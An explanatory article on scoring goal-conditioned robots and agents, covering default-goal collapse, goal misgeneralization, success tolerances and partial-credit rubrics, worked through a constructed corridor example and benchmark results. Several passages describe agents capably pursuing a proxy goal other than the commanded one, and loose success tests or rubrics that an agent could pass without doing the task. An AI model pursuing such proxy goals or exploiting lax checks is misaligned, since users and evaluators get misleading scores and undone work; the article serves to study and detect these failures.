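# Measuring whether goal-conditioned agents pursue the commanded goal: binary success, partial credit, distance and goal confusion

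## Commanded goals, reached goals and default goals

A goal-conditioned agent is a computer program that chooses its actions based on its observations and a goal it is given. One trained program can therefore do many jobs. For example, a mobile robot can drive to whichever room the user names, and a robot arm can lift whichever object the instruction mentions. Researchers mostly score these agents by how often they do what the user asked, but a low score doesn't show why an agent failed. It may have headed for the right goal and fallen short because it dropped the object or got lost. It may also have competently reached a different goal that was familiar from training, in which case it may already have the skill to do what the user asked.

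The *commanded goal* is the goal that the agent receives for an episode (a single attempt, from start to stop), as a state, an image or a sentence. The *reached goal* is the goal whose conditions the agent's behaviour met. The two are the same when the agent succeeds, but the agent may instead reach a different goal or none.

### A policy that takes a goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. π(a | s) is the probability that the policy π takes action a in state s. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), also takes a goal g as input. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) cites Kaelbling (1993) for the idea and notes that goals are typically states of the environment but can also be given in natural language.

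A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal g as input, but its actions need not depend on g. A policy that assigns the same action probabilities in a given state for every g still counts as goal-conditioned, much as f(x, y) = x is still a function of two variables.

In a simple example, an agent moves through a maze. Its state is its position, along with its body's posture if it has a body, and its goal is another state elsewhere in the maze. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of such mazes and other simulated tasks. The policy should maximize the expected value of Σ γ^t δ_g(s_t), summed over the time steps t of an episode. In a maze with discrete positions, δ_g(s_t) is 1 if the state at step t is the goal and 0 otherwise. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes an early arrival worth more than a late one. For evaluation, *OGBench* uses five fixed pairs of start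 and goal for each task, runs several episodes per pair with small random shifts, and averages the success rates.

When positions are continuous, an agent almost never lands exactly on a given point, so researchers have to decide how close counts as success. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) assigns every goal g a function f_g that returns 1 for states that satisfy the goal and 0 for all others. Such a function is a *success test*. For a robot arm that pushes a box across a table, f_g returns 1 when the box is within a tolerance ε of the target, regardless of the arm's final position. *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, uses much the same construction, in which a function φ maps the state to the achieved goal and the reward is 0 inside the tolerance and −1 outside it.

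The learning method of Andrychowicz and colleagues makes use of episodes that miss the commanded goal. The algorithm stores such an episode a second time, replacing the commanded goal with the one the agent reached, and learns from this copy as a success. They give the example of a hockey shot that misses the net on the right but would have scored if the net had been further over. Replacing the goal this way is sensible for training but would be useless for evaluation, because every episode would pass.

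A language-instructed robot receives its goal as a sentence. A vision-language-action (VLA) model maps camera images and an instruction to movements. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence that predicts a short run of future actions from recent observations and a context. The context is conventionally just an instruction such as "clean up the kitchen", but π0.7 also accepts other inputs, including pictures of how the scene should look a moment later. The commanded goal is whatever the context asks for, and a person or a simulator tests success by checking, for example, whether the right cup ended up on the right shelf.

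### Held-out goals and default goals

A *held-out goal* is one that the agent never received as a command in training, or never received in the current scene. The second case matters most for robots. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) explains that people who collect demonstrations record only some of the tasks that are feasible in a scene. The rest are under-observed in that scene, even if the robot has met the same objects and movements elsewhere. For example, a robot may have picked up a ketchup bottle a hundred times, but never from a table where the demonstrators always reached for the soup.

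This habit of data collection produces *default goals*, which the agent tends to pursue whatever the command, usually because they were frequent in training. Fang and colleagues exposed such goals by giving VLA models only camera images, with no instruction, on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. One model, OpenVLA-OFT, still completed the expected task in 69.1% of episodes on average, and another, π0.5, in 51.7%. On the part of LIBERO where every task shares one scene and only the wording varies, the figures dropped to about 10%. So on the other parts, the models could often complete the expected task using the images without the command.

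In *RoboFollow*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) measure how much a scene reveals about its task. Their *scene entropy* is the average uncertainty, in bits, about which task a training episode shows once the scene is known. It is zero if every scene has a single task, and one bit corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tasks. Scene entropy is 0.880 bits for LIBERO's four standard suites and 3.782 bits for RoboFollow, which Guo and colleagues designed so that the robot needs the instruction.

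A default goal can also come from an earlier stage of training. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents to seek an object of one shape and colour, and often then trained them on a second object. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first, or neither if it reached none within 200 steps. Preferences for features of the first object persisted after the second stage, even when the second object lacked those features. These agents took no commands, so the result is about how preferences form rather than how agents handle instructions, but it is a reason not to assume that the default goal is the one trained most recently.

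*Default-goal collapse* is a failure in which an agent goes to its default goal although the command names another. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept each scene the same and changed only which object the instruction named, always choosing another that the robot could see and reach. Across four models in simulation, the robot went toward the original target in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials and toward the commanded one in 0.5% to 13.0%. On physical robots, π0.5 went for the original target in 80.8% of trials and the commanded one in 10.8%. The models mostly performed the original task competently. In simulation, FastWAM completed it in 95.0% of trials and never completed the commanded task.

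Jiang and colleagues found that simple classifiers could recover the newly commanded object from these models' internal activations with high accuracy. However, this information rarely determines which object the robot picks up.

Collapse comes in degrees, and better training reduces it. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 on a task called "Reverse Bussing". In the training data, trash goes into the trash bin and dishes go into a bin for dirty dishes; the test instruction reverses this. Their earlier models struggled with such reversals, and π0.7 did significantly better. However, a second reversal, from microwave to fridge, depended on generated pictures of the desired result. A default also doesn't have to be a specific place or object. *CAST* (2025) reports on a navigation robot that moved well but largely ignored language. It could still succeed at an instruction such as "move between the rows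 of chairs", because a robot may do that just by avoiding collisions.

### Goal misgeneralization and failures of capability

Default-goal collapse is a close relative of a problem that safety researchers described for agents without any command input. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, say that *goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent, placed in an environment that differs from training, earns low reward because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward. They call the reward used in training the intended objective, R, and the one that fits the agent's conduct the behavioural objective, R′. (Their formal version adds a statistical test of whether the behaviour is goal-directed at all.)

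The best-known example from Langosco and colleagues is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles as well as before. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this failure.

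An agent that died or got stuck counted as a capability failure, and one that missed the coin but reached the end counted as goal misgeneralization. The researchers also worked out how often an agent would touch the coin by accident if it couldn't see it, since even an agent that isn't pursuing coins collects some on the way.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set a stricter condition. The agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, but its behaviour must be inconsistent with that goal and consistent with another. They provisionally define "capable" to mean that a little further tuning would get the agent to do the task well. "Consistent with a goal" means that an observer can view the behaviour as performing that task well. It does not imply that the agent represents the goal internally or desires it. "Pursue" is best read in the same sense.

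One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in the same simulated world. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it could learn in training by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one spot, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it faithfully, was penalised repeatedly and scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

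*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) formally explains why training leaves such goals in place, using the idea of a proxy goal, which calls for much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training situations. Suppose that training finds a policy whose average score is within some margin ε of the best possible, with scores scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the situations that separate the two goals make up a share of training no larger than ε, a policy can fall within that margin and still pursue the proxy once deployed, because its mistakes in training are too rare to lower its average score much. A robot dataset in which each scene has one task is an extreme case, since "do the usual thing here" and "do what the instruction says" always call for the same behaviour.

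Whether a given collapse meets Shah and colleagues' definition depends on whether the robot could have done what the command asked, which success rates alone don't show. Fang and colleagues removed the usual target from the scene and repeated the same unfamiliar instructions. Average success across three models doubled, from 20.0% to 40.0%, so the robots had some ability that the familiar object had masked. They still failed in most episodes after the target was removed, probably at least partly because they lacked the skill, and real agents tend to combine this kind of failure with pursuit of the wrong goal.

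Guo and colleagues try to distinguish wrong goals from failed execution by scoring the two separately. Their Intent Score measures whether the robot selects the right object, relation or movement, and their Execution Score measures whether it physically completes that step. In one set of tasks about spatial relations, the model π0 had an Intent Score of 98.2% on familiar layouts and 0.0% after the objects swapped places, with the instruction unchanged. On familiar tasks about colour, size and shape, GR00T N1.6 scored 70.9% for intent and 51.2% for execution, so the robot fairly often chose correctly but failed to complete the step. A low Intent Score doesn't show what the robot pursued instead, which is also needed to diagnose default-goal collapse.

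### The corridor test

A small constructed example lets us check each kind of score by hand. An agent starts at 0 m in a straight corridor with three goals. Goal D, at +10 m, is the default goal from training. The other two goals are held out: N is at +12 m, just beyond D, and F is at −10 m, in the opposite direction. An episode succeeds if the agent stops within 1 m of the commanded goal. If the agent is commanded to reach N but stops exactly at D, it is 2 m from N and misses the success threshold by 1 m.

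Three imaginary agents each face 36 episodes, 12 for each of three commanded goals. The default agent always walks to D and stops there. The weak agent always heads toward the commanded goal, but for each command it arrives in only 4 of the 12 episodes and stops halfway in the other 8. The random agent always reaches one of the three goals, and for each command it stops at each goal 4 times.

| Agent | D commanded | N commanded | F commanded | Successes |
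|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 12 stops at D | 12 stops at D | 12 stops at D | 12 + 0 + 0 = 12 of 36 |
| Weak | 4 at D, 8 at +5 m | 4 at N, 8 at +6 m | 4 at F, 8 at −5 m | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 of 36 |
| Random | 4 each at D, N and F | 4 each at D, N and F | 4 each at D, N and F | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 of 36 |

All three agents are designed to have a success rate of one in three. The default agent is a pure case of default-goal collapse. The weak agent is a pure failure of capability. In 24 episodes it stops halfway, far from every goal, so its reached goal is "none". The random agent serves the same purpose as the invisible coin in CoinRun, because its successes show what an agent can score when where it goes is unrelated to the command. The remaining questions are which scores distinguish these three agents and which would give the default agent credit for stopping 2 m short of N.

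## Binary success and what a pass or fail can hide

The success rate is the share of episodes in which the agent passes the success test of the commanded goal. Over N episodes it is

SR = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N,

where S_i is 1 if episode i passes and 0 otherwise. Timeouts normally count as 0, as they do in *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms. All three agents in the corridor test score 12 out of 36.

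Before computing the success rate, researchers have to decide how close to the goal an agent must get to succeed, and whether it must stop there or can just pass through. In the corridor, where three agents tie, loosening either requirement gives the highest success rate to an agent that ignores the command.

### The success test, the tolerance and the stop

For a robot arm, the success test is usually a list of conditions. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) defines each goal as a set of statements, such as "A is on B" or "X is open", that must all be true. *ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) recommends four conditions for a robot that searches a building for an object: the robot issues a stop action, it is somewhere its body fits, it is within about 1 m of the object's surface, and the object is in view.

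An agent with no relevant skill can pass a badly written test. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a case where an agent that returns nothing counts as successful, although it can't look up information or interpret ticket rules.

Success tolerances vary widely. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) suggested twice the width of the agent's body, which came to 0.4 m in its simulated houses. *IndustryNav* (2025), a benchmark of navigation in industrial settings, uses 2 m. In one of its scenes, eight models together succeeded in 4 of 32 episodes at that tolerance, and would have succeeded in 17 at 10 m. Two other scenes had one success each, but seven failures ended within 10 m of the goal in one scene, compared with one in the other.

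Anderson and colleagues also suggested reporting scores over a range of tolerances. For the corridor agents, the number of successes out of 36 changes as follows:

| Tolerance | Default | Weak | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 m | 24 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 m | 24 | 28 | 20 |
| 6 m | 24 | 36 | 20 |

At 2 m, a stop at D also counts as reaching N, so the default agent passes all 12 episodes in which the command was N. The random agent gains 8 successes, 4 from stopping at D when the command was N and 4 from stopping at N when the command was D. The weak agent gains none, because its failed episodes end 5 or 6 m short. So the weak agent, the only one that always heads for the commanded goal, now ranks last. It overtakes the others once the tolerance is wide enough to count stopping halfway as success.

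To prevent one stop from counting for two goals, the tolerance must be less than half the distance between the two closest goals. If two goals both have tolerance ε, a stop that passes both tests is at most ε from each goal, so the goals are at most 2ε apart. No stop can pass both tests if the goals are farther apart than that.

D and N are 2 m apart, so the tolerance should be below 1 m. At the original setting of 1 m, an agent that stopped at +11 m, midway between them, would pass for both goals. None of the three agents stops there, but a real agent with a default goal doesn't stop at the same point every time. At a tolerance of 1.5 m, an agent that stopped at D would still fail the test for N, but one that overshot D by 0.6 m would pass. Researchers can check the rule from the list of goals before they run any episodes.

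Stopping matters for a similar reason. Anderson and colleagues worried that an agent might stumble on the goal without recognizing it, so they wanted the agent to signal when it had finished and the evaluator to measure its position at that moment rather than at a more favourable earlier one.

Work on robot arms often uses the looser rule. *SOLE-R1* (2026) counts an episode as successful if the condition holds at any time step, even if the robot lifts the object only briefly. LIBERO's simulator ends the episode as soon as all the conditions are true, so the result doesn't show whether the robot would have stopped there. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023), a robot pushes a cube to within 2 cm of a target. The paper warns that the cube is much more likely to slide through the target by accident than to come to rest there.

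If passing through a goal counted as success in the corridor, the random agent's successes would rise from 12 to 16, because it crosses D whenever it walks to N. The default agent would stay at 12, but only because its default is the nearer goal. If its default were N, it would cross D on the way every time and score 24.

Navigation researchers often report both the ordinary success rate, which counts episodes where the agent finishes within a set distance of the goal, and the *oracle success rate*. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026) defines the oracle rate as the share of episodes in which the agent comes within that distance at any time, and gives 3 m as the typical tolerance for robots that follow route descriptions. It treats a large gap between the two rates as a sign that the agent has trouble learning when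 to stop. In *C²Nav*, Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026) reported an oracle rate of 41% and an ordinary rate of 31% for one version of their system over 100 episodes, so in ten episodes the robot reached the right area but finished outside it.

The survey's reading is reasonable when the agent is pursuing the commanded goal. But the corridor agent that defaults to N would also show a gap, 24 against 12, even though it has no trouble stopping and stops at N every time.

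Most failures may have little to do with stopping. In *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), the language model Claude Opus 5.5 steered a simulated robot and succeeded in 82 of 100 episodes. It chose to stop in all 18 failed episodes, but had come within 3 m of the goal in only 5 of them. One cause was that several objects or openings in view could match the one mentioned in the instruction, and the agent settled on the first or most noticeable. For example, when told to take "the leftmost door", it chose an open door in the centre of its view. Opus 5.5 made these diagnoses by reading the logs, and no human independently checked them, so they are provisional.

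### Success in a scene with one usual task

The overall success rate also depends on how often the evaluator commands each goal. If p_g is the share of episodes that command goal g, and SR_g is the success rate in those episodes, then

SR = Σ p_g · SR_g, summed over all goals.

For the default agent, SR_g is 1 for D and 0 for the other goals, so its overall rate is p_D, the share of episodes that command D. That share is one third in the corridor test. If the evaluator commanded D in 30 of the 36 episodes, the default agent would score 83% and the weak agent would still score 33%. If every command were D, the default agent would score 100%, the same as a perfect agent.

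Many robot benchmarks come close to this last case, because each scene has one usual task. Researchers can find out how much this matters by taking the instruction away. Fang and colleagues, whose vision-only results on LIBERO came up earlier, removed it at test time from models that had learned with it. Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained a model without any instructions and compared it with one trained normally. The suite in which every task shares one scene is LIBERO-Goal, which has ten tasks. The success rates on all four LIBERO suites, in percent, were:

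| Model | Instruction | Spatial | Object | Long | Goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | given | 97.6 | 98.4 | 94.5 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | removed at test time | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 | 69.1 |
| π0.5 | given | 98.8 | 98.2 | 92.4 | 98.0 | 96.9 |
| π0.5 | removed at test time | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 | 51.7 |
| Lian and colleagues' model | given | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
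| Lian and colleagues' model | never given, even in training | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 | 71.4 |

The success rates of about 10% on LIBERO-Goal are what one would expect from competent robots with no access to the command. If such a robot completes one of the ten tasks in every episode, and the evaluator commands all ten equally often, the chance that it completes the commanded task is 1 in 10. This holds whether the robot always performs the same task or varies, so the success rate doesn't show which it does.

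Lian and colleagues found an even smaller difference on 24 tasks from RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks. The model trained without language succeeded in 44.6% of episodes and the one trained with it in 47.8%. The second figure alone therefore doesn't show how often the robot follows instructions, since a model that never received any succeeded almost as often.

They explain this with an inequality from information theory, I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v), where ℓ is the instruction, a is the robot's actions and v is the scene. The left-hand side is how much the actions reveal about the instruction beyond what the scene already reveals. The right-hand side is essentially Guo and colleagues' scene entropy. If each scene has one task, both sides are zero. A robot that reads every word and one that reads none can then behave identically, and no score computed from their behaviour in those scenes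 can distinguish them. With ten equally likely tasks in one scene, the limit rises to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

In *LangGap*, Hou and Zhao (2026) make the same criticism, that existing benchmarks assign only one task to each layout. LIBERO-Goal, one of LIBERO's four suites, is an exception, but averaging over the suites hides this.

A large drop after removing the instruction is harder to interpret than a small one. π0, the predecessor of π0.5, fell from 94.2% to 18.5% in Fang and colleagues' test. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) found that SmolVLA, a small model, fell from 89.2% to 0.0% on the Object suite, where OpenVLA-OFT kept 96.0%. SmolVLA may depend on the instruction to identify which object the user wants, or it may stop working because an empty instruction is so unlike its training data.

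*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff, 2026) gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. The models π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 reacted strongly to an empty instruction but comparatively little to one that named an object not in the scene. Lian and colleagues' design avoids this problem because a model that never received instructions can't be disrupted by their absence. Another option is to give an instruction that names a different feasible task.

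### When one bit stops separating systems

Even where the command clearly matters, a pass-or-fail score records very little of what happened. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight benchmarks, mostly of language-model agents that write code. They grouped agents into tiers, where a tier contains agents that the benchmark cannot separate statistically.

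On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix problems in real software, the top ten agents solved between 76% and 80% of the tasks and formed a single tier. The tests were also unreliable relative to the gaps between agents. Neighbours in the ranking were typically 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points apart, but stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions.

The other problem is that a pass doesn't show how far a run exceeded the threshold. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests, and its contest scores put the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues replaced the scores with a pass for matching the median human contestant, all ten fell into one tier, although nearly half of all runs beat that contestant. Adding partial credit up to the median contestant's level didn't separate the models, but giving credit above that level restored the three tiers. Setting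 the passing threshold at the contest winner's score separated the newer models into two tiers, but gave 89% of the older models zero on every task.

Binary scoring doesn't always make agents harder to tell apart. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass or fail separated the top ten into four tiers, while the graded score separated them into only three.

Pass or fail also hides differences between failures. Batra and colleagues point out that a robot that travels 30 m and stops just outside the tolerance gets the same 0 as one that never moves. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, dropped pass or fail for this reason. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) compared robot policies on the same recorded episodes and found that partial credit tended to distinguish the policies after fewer trials than pass or fail did. None of this shows whether finer scores would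 also reveal an agent's goal.

### The case for pass or fail

The strongest argument for binary success is that it measures whether the agent did what the user asked. A robot that nearly puts the soup in the basket is no use to someone who wants it there. Dong and colleagues keep a pass-or-fail check in their own proposal, and an agent that fails it scores 0 however well it did otherwise.

A good success test can also check that the agent didn't change what it should have left alone. *OpenApps* (2025), which tests agents that operate phone-style apps, counts a task as complete only if all the conditions on the final state hold. According to the paper, checking for only one change is easy to exploit, since an agent could pass by buying the requested flight even if it also sent the user's card details to a third party.

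A binary score still misses any condition left out of the success criteria. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small grid mazes that contained a key but no door. It reached the goal in 98.9% of runs and picked up the useless key in 17%.

Success rates are also easier to compare across tasks than most alternatives. A rate of 70% means that seven in ten attempts achieved the commanded result, whether the task was to open a drawer or find a chair. A partial-credit score of 70% of the steps depends on how someone divided the task into steps. Comparing success rates still requires similar tolerances, so a rate measured with a tolerance of 0.4 m isn't comparable to one measured with 3 m. Binary success can be quite informative in practice. *RoboEval* (2025) calls it an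 incomplete measure, but found that across all its tasks no other metric varied more between robot policies.

Finally, binary success is hard to inflate with incidental steps. If the command is to put the soup in the basket and the robot puts the ketchup there instead, it scores 0, even though it approached an object, grasped it, lifted it, carried it to the right place and let go.

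## Partial credit for completed steps

How much partial credit that robot gets depends on how the steps are worded. Suppose a rubric (a list of scored steps) has five items: grasp an object, lift it, carry it to the basket, let go, and leave the soup in the basket. The robot that delivers the ketchup completes four of them and scores 0.8. If every item names the soup, the same robot scores 0. A robot that delivers the soup scores 1 on both rubrics, so testing them only on successful runs wouldn't reveal the difference.

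Partial-credit scores usually run from 0 to 1 and reflect how many of the required steps or conditions an episode satisfied. They can help distinguish a capability failure from default-goal collapse, but only if the steps depend on the command.

### Fractions, stages and caps

The simplest form is a fraction. Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026), in *MAGMA-Bench*, have a language model direct one to three simulated robots through long jobs, such as sorting a warehouse. Their *goal completion* is the share of required subgoals that the agent has completed by the end of an episode, averaged over N episodes:

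GC = (k₁/K₁ + k₂/K₂ + … + k_N/K_N) / N,

where episode i requires K_i subgoals and the agent completes k_i of them. Every episode counts equally, however many subgoals it has. If the user interrupts job X to ask for Y, the benchmark splits X into the part due before the interruption and the part due after it, so there are three subgoals in all.

A successful episode completes all its subgoals, so GC = SR + (1 − SR) · f, where f is the average share of subgoals completed in failed episodes. We can therefore calculate f from published results. Bernat and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which succeeded in 39.3% of missions that take 16 to 30 actions, with goal completion of 66.6%. It therefore completed, on average, about 45% of the subgoals in the missions it failed. On missions of 66 to 90 actions, its success rate was 21.9% and its goal completion was 37.2%, so it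 completed only about 20% of the subgoals in failed missions.

Other researchers give some steps more points than others. Yakefu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *RoboChallenge*, divide each of 30 tabletop tasks for physical robots into stages worth 10 points in total. For opening a drawer, the stages are:

| Stage | Points | Needed for success |
|---|---|---|
| The arm reaches the drawer region | 2 | yes |
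| The gripper turns toward the handle | 3 | yes |
| The drawer is open | 4 | yes |
| The arm returns to its original position | 1 | no |

The score for one attempt is the sum of the points for completed stages, minus half a point for each retry. Ten attempts give a total out of 100. A robot that succeeds after many retries can therefore score lower than one that completes every stage without retries until it fails at the last.

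The models π0 and CogACT each scored 50 out of 100 on the drawer task with a success rate of 0%. A robot would get this score if it reached the drawer and turned its gripper toward the handle in all ten attempts but never opened the drawer.

A third form reserves full marks for success. *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Embodied Mind, Physical Action, and Mind-Action Composition* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Mind2Act World, a set of 30 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. A successful episode scores 100, and a failed one gets whatever lower credit the task's rules allow. When the robot assembles meals from a conveyor belt, for example, it earns credit for each requested item that it releases into the correct tray. It gets 100 only if it also completes every order and retrieves the trays.

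Under this rule, a failure never outscores a success, but a failed episode could still get 99 points. In practice, the partial credit in Huang and colleagues' results was small. On the tasks that combine memory with physical skill, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 12.0% of episodes and averaged 13.3 points, so its failed episodes averaged about 1.5 points. The scales differ between tasks, and Huang and colleagues advise against comparing scores across tasks.

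### How weights and grouping set the result

The robot scores 50 points without opening the drawer because the first two stages were assigned half the total. If the four stages were weighted 1, 1, 7 and 1, the same behaviour would score 20. Both sets of weights are defensible. The first reflects how much of the movement the robot has completed, and the second is closer to what the user wanted.

Grouping the steps has a similar effect. In *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026) tested agents that research a subject on the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. Each task is divided into checkpoints, and a program checks the steps within each checkpoint with some help from language models. One task is to make slides on the history of video games, and its checkpoints have 6, 8, 4 and 4 steps. An agent that misses one step in each checkpoint scores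 0 if a checkpoint counts only when complete, 0.80 if each checkpoint earns the fraction completed, and 0.82 if all 22 steps count equally.

Gill and colleagues reported all of these scores, as well as the success rate. Three of their agents had the following results, in percent:

| Agent | Success rate | Complete checkpoints | Average fraction of a checkpoint | Fraction of all steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
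| Perplexity Comet | 2.7 | 35.4 | 70.0 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.5, text only | 0 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, text and screenshots | 0 | 16.7 | 42.5 | 39.1 |

Comet, the best agent, scores from 2.7 to 70.0 for the same work, depending on the scoring method. GPT-5.5 beats Claude Opus 4.7 on complete checkpoints but narrowly loses on the two finer scores. High scores didn't guarantee usable work. One of Comet's slide decks passed 59% of its steps but completed only 14% of its checkpoints, and Gill and colleagues judged it practically unusable because the layout was a mess.

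### Goal-neutral and goal-specific steps

The choice of steps matters more than their weights when an agent may be pursuing the wrong goal. A step is *goal-neutral* between two commands if any given behavior would earn the same credit for it under both. "Grasp an object" is goal-neutral between a command to fetch the soup and one to fetch the ketchup. "Grasp the soup" is *goal-specific*, because it counts only under the command to fetch the soup.

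Scoring the corridor test with two rubrics shows how much the choice of steps affects the result. The first rubric gives one point each for leaving the start, stopping at any goal, and stopping at the commanded goal, and divides the total by three. The second counts only steps that depend on which goal was commanded. It gives one point each for moving toward that goal and stopping at it, and divides the total by two.

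| Agent | Success rate | First rubric | Second rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Weak | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.67 |

On the first rubric, the default agent leaves the start and stops at a goal in all 36 episodes, and 12 of those stops are at the commanded goal, so it gets 84 of 108 possible points. The random agent also gets 84. The weak agent always leaves the start too, but it stops at a goal in only 12 episodes, so it gets 60. It comes last, as it did with the 2 m tolerance, even though it always heads for the commanded goal.

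Changing the weights wouldn't solve this problem. The default and weak agents differ only on the middle step, so the default agent ranks higher as long as that step earns any credit. Reserving full marks for success wouldn't help either, because this rubric already does that. The default agent's failures score two points out of three, and the weak agent's score one.

The second rubric ranks the weak agent first, and any weights that give some credit for direction would keep it there. But the default agent gets half marks, partly because walking to D also moves it toward N. Moving in the positive direction distinguishes pursuit of D from pursuit of F, but not from pursuit of N. If the agent's default were F, its score would drop to 0.33, below the random agent's 0.44, so the order of those two agents depends on where the goals are.

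Researchers can calculate what a default agent would score before they run any episodes. Suppose an agent always completes its default goal and does nothing else. Let p be the share of episodes that command the default, and let q be the average score that this behaviour earns under the other commands. The agent's score is

p + (1 − p) · q.

For the first corridor rubric, p is 1/3 and q is 2/3, so the score is 0.78. For the second, q is 0.5 when N is commanded and 0 when F is commanded. The average q is therefore 0.25, and the score is 0.50. With ten equally frequent commands and a q of 0.8, as in the looser soup rubric, an agent that performs the same task every time would score 0.82 with a success rate of 0.10.

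Many published rubrics mix the two kinds of steps. In Yakefu and colleagues' drawer task, returning the arm to its original position fits almost any command equally well. The task has only one drawer to open, but if there were two side by side, a robot that opened the wrong one could also get the points for reaching the drawer region, and perhaps those for turning toward a handle, depending on how strictly the evaluator read the rubric. Huang and colleagues' meal task is safer because both the item and the tray have to match the order, so a robot that always serves the same dish earns credit only when that dish was ordered.

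Some goal conditions hold even if the robot does nothing. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics*, had AI coding agents write programs that control simulated robots. One task, hanging a wrench on a hook, has three goal conditions: the wrench's ring is around the hook, the wrench presses against the hook, and the wrench is almost still. An untouched wrench is already still, so an idle robot scores 1/3. The score was exactly 1/3 in 80% of the episodes of this task.

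*How VLAs (Really) Work In Open-World Environments* (Rasouli, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides a more extreme case. It studies the two best robot policies from a competition on BEHAVIOR-1K, a set of simulated household chores. BEHAVIOR-1K's standard partial-credit measure, the Q-score, is the fraction of subgoals that are true at the end. Rasouli and colleagues added subgoals for nearby objects that the robot should leave undisturbed, such as a chopping board. On the cabbage-cooking task, the winning policy scored 0 on the Q-score and 0.39 on the new measure. A robot that never moved would have scored about 0.56 on the new measure, because it wouldn't have knocked anything over.

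The new measure is meant to capture safety, so an idle robot should earn points on it, but it would be misleading as a measure of progress toward the command. Subtracting an idle robot's score removes this kind of credit, but not credit for steps that any active robot completes on the way to any goal.

### When partial credit changes the ranking

In ordinary comparisons between agents, partial credit often raises their scores without changing their ranking. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 30 agent benchmarks and re-scored the three that record several checks per task: HarveyAI-Lab (legal work), τ²-bench (conversational agents that use tools) and TheAgentCompany (office work). A strict rule counts a run as a success only if it passes every check, while a soft rule gives it the fraction of checks passed.

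| Benchmark | Agents | Strict score | Soft score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarveyAI-Lab | 5 | 0.2% | 29.3% | 0.975 |
| τ²-bench | 7 | 80.0% | 89.2% | 1.000 |
| TheAgentCompany | 18 | 15.1% | 34.0% | 0.986 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that both rules put the agents in the same order. HarveyAI-Lab's correlation of 0.975 is what results if two of the five agents tie under one rule and the order is otherwise identical. Without ties, any change in the order would give a correlation of at most 0.9. So soft scoring may have separated two tied agents on HarveyAI-Lab without reversing any pair.

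Krsteski and colleagues warn that the sample is small and that the correlations describe these runs rather than agents in general. If agents differ mainly in competence, those that complete more steps also tend to finish more tasks, so both rules agree. There is reason to expect a different result for agents that pursue the wrong goal, because an agent with a strong default goal can become better at grasping, carrying and placing without completing the commanded task any more often. The re-scoring used the results of each check, which don't show what other goal a failed run may have reached.

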